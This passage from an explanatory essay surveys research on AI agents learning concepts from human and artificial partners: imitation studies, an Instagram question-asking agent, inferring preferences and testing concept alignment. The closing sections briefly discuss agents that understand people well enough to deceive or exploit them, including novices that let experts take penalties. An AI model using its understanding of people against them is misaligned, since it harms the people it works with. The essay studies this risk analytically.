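In all 1,000 trials, the finished agent went round in the direction the expert had shown, although the other direction would have earned just as much. It continued to do well for several times as long as the demonstration had lasted. It could also follow recordings of a human player, although it had trained without human data. Only one person provided these recordings, so the result may not hold for people in general.

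In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, an earlier version of the work, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) report that the agent could still find and remember the route when up to 30% of the expert's movements were random. They also prove that an agent has no reason to copy an expert if it can see everything its rewards depend on and learns about each situation separately, because it learns nothing new from the expert's behaviour. Partners are useful to a learner that lacks information or has to generalise.

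In a simple world with four spheres, the agent learned first to follow an expert, then to remember the order of the spheres, and finally to find that order by experiment when no expert was there. Agents that never had an expert didn't reach this last stage. The agent needed a partner only to acquire the skill, which supports the practical claim about social priors. But the researchers attribute the solitary agents' failure to unsystematic exploration, which a better method might correct.

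### Asking people questions

Human partners can answer an agent's questions about the categories people use, but they can also ignore the questions. In *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this on Instagram, where their agent posted questions under people's pictures for eight months, such as "What type of flowers are those on top of the building?" It used the answers to train a network that answers questions about images.

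The agent's reward had two parts:

*R* = α · *R*<sub>interaction</sub> + (1 − α) · *R*<sub>knowledge</sub>.

The interaction reward was high for questions that people were likely to answer, judging by earlier replies. The knowledge reward was high for questions whose answers the image network predicted with low confidence. The constant α, between 0 and 1, set the balance between the two rewards. Other agents used only one of the rewards, or used both but built their questions word by word instead of choosing from a learned range of realistic questions.

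| Agent | Questions that got a useful answer at the end | Effect on image recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 33%, up from 22% | Accuracy rose from 18.1% to 39.4% |
| Knowledge reward only | 12.3% | Accuracy levelled off at 31.4% |
| Interaction reward only | The highest share | No useful improvement |
| Both rewards, questions built word by word | 6%, when the researchers stopped it | No useful improvement |

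The agent designed only to gain knowledge asked long, difficult questions, and people lost interest, while the one designed only to get answers kept asking about colours and the time of day. The most successful agent asked 236,000 questions and got about 70,000 replies.

Krishna and colleagues also trained the network on the same number of labels from existing collections, and its accuracy was only 17.5%. This is weaker evidence for interaction over records than it appears, because the test used pictures and questions from social media, the same kind of material the agent had been learning from. A fairer comparison would use a record of answers to questions about Instagram pictures. Each conversation consisted of one question and at most one useful reply, so the agent could choose what to ask but didn't discuss the answer.

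The experiment required a lot of human work. Paid workers checked every question for offensive content before the agent posted it. Each question began with a statement that it came from a computer science research project. But the users had not asked to take part, and the researchers sent them an explanation only afterwards.

### Raising a machine like a child

A more ambitious version of learning with people is to raise a machine as parents raise a child. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it, rather than programming an adult mind. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. More recently, Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that systems that learn in continual contact with people might form concepts and expectations in line with human ones from the start, so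 that developers would not have to correct them later.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that the same upbringing doesn't help a learner that lacks suitable inborn drives. Children care about praise and correction, and they want company and approval. A machine without such drives could hear the same praise and treat it as background noise.

The copying experiments illustrate part of this problem. Ndousse's novices all had the same experts around them, but only those with an additional learning task benefited. The others lacked a way to learn from what they saw, whereas Byrnes is concerned with what a learner wants. An agent could have both attention and memory and still use its knowledge of people against them.

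The objection is weaker for concepts than for values. Language models have learned many of the ways people group things from text, without a child's need for affection. A machine might learn what people call kindness from a family or from novels without wanting to be kind. If developers want a machine's upbringing to shape its motives, they would have to build in the drives that make upbringing work, rather than start with Turing's blank notebook.

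### Records first, interaction later

Chatbots are usually trained on text and then on human feedback, which already combines two of the designs. Records supply most of the concepts, so a partner can concentrate on teaching what the records lack, such as a convention that changed yesterday.

Kovač and colleagues also tested language models in their grid worlds by turning the scenes into text. In one task, the scripted character named the colour of the box containing the apple. After reading five worked examples, GPT-4 solved 15 of 20 rounds. A player who opened boxes at random would do that well only about 2% of the time. But when the examples involved other objects and GPT-4 had to apply the hint to boxes for the first time, it solved 11 of 20, which is close to chance. Twenty rounds is a small sample, and results from a 2023 model are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

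There is still little evidence that interaction adds much after training on records. In the BabyLM competition, teachers brought little benefit, though the tests mostly measured grammar. The Diplomacy agent that started from recorded human games and then improved by self-play is more encouraging, but its partners were artificial.

Records also make it harder to notice what an agent has not yet learned. Pezzulo and colleagues warn that people tend to assume a fluent speaker understands the world as they do. An agent that uses the word "promise" correctly in every ordinary conversation may still apply it differently from people in an unusual case.

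### Three trips for coffee

Alice's trip to the restaurant shows how a difference in grouping can lead a machine to the wrong goal. Alice treats all buildings as obstacles, while the machine groups unlocked buildings with streets as places to walk through. In Rane and colleagues' mazes, a slightly lighter shade of blue marked the openings, so a person could easily treat a whole block as solid.

Suppose the machine watches three trips. On one, Alice can reach the bakery by street, and she goes there. On the other two, the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, and she goes to the restaurant. Suppose also that people go to the best place they think they can reach 95% of the time. The probability of these three trips then depends on both her taste and her grouping:

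| How Alice groups buildings | If she prefers the bakery | If she prefers the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| As the machine does | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
| All as obstacles | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |

A machine that takes its own grouping for granted uses only the upper row. If it had no opinion about her taste at first, it is now 95% sure that she prefers the restaurant. A machine that considers both groupings equally likely at first uses the whole table and is about 90% sure that she prefers the bakery. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same trips. In symbols, the better machine calculates

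*P*(*R*, *T*′ | ζ) ∝ *P*(ζ | *R*, *T*′) · *P*(*R*, *T*′),

where ζ stands for the trips, *R* for what she wants and *T*′ for the town as she sees it.

The same mistake could harm people. Rane and colleagues give the example of people who don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible. A program that doesn't allow for this would infer that they don't want the money.

Mistakes of this kind may matter more for agents that plan far ahead. The upper bound on the resulting loss contains the factor γ/(1 − γ)², where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. The bound describes the worst case, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

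### Testing with new cases

A developer can't confirm that an agent shares a concept by checking labels that both sides have already agreed on. In the eight-shape example, four labels fit both "square" and "matching", which means large and black or small and white. If a person means "square" and a machine has learned "matching", the machine would get a perfect score on a test of those four shapes but mislabel all of the other four.

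Random new cases may not show which of two readings of a concept an agent has learned when the readings rarely give different answers. If they differ in one case out of a hundred, 100 random cases will miss the difference 37% of the time. It is more efficient to write down the likely wrong readings and look for cases where they give different answers from the intended one. For instance, a picture of a wolf on grass and one of an empty snowy field would expose a classifier that identifies wolves by the snow.

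Kovač's two doors were a test of this kind because they distinguished learning that pointing shows which object to use from learning a set of rules about boxes and levers. Bhoopchand and colleagues propose another for their agent, which may have remembered either the order of the spheres or just a path across the landscape. If the researchers moved the spheres when the expert left but kept their order, an agent that had learned the order would go to the new positions, while one that had learned a path would go to the old ones.

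Such tests also need a realistic human standard. In Rane's mazes, 98% or 99% of participants inferred the person's preference correctly in three of the four situations, but only 70% in the hard one, where the person had overlooked the openings. An agent that disagrees with one person about a new case may still agree with many others, so a tester should compare it with a group. Rane and colleagues argue that cognitive science already has useful tools for aligning the concepts of people and machines.

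### Partners pass on bad habits too

An agent can share people's concepts without sharing their values. A con artist, for example, needs a good grasp of "promise" and "mistaken belief" to deceive anyone. Even in Ndousse's simple game, the novices used their understanding of the experts to let the experts incur the penalties. Rane and colleagues treat shared concepts as a requirement for shared values, but meeting that requirement doesn't guarantee shared values.

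Learning from partners doesn't close this gap, because the agent picks up whatever its partners do. When the expert in Bhoopchand's study demonstrated a wrong route, the agent followed it and kept repeating it after the expert had left, even though it lost points. It had trained almost entirely with reliable experts, so it had no reason to learn when to distrust one. The researchers suggest adding experts that make mistakes or have different goals. An agent could practise deciding whom to trust in a task from *SocialAI* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2021), where one guide lies about which door to use, another tells the truth, and the agent has to find out from a third character which one to believe.
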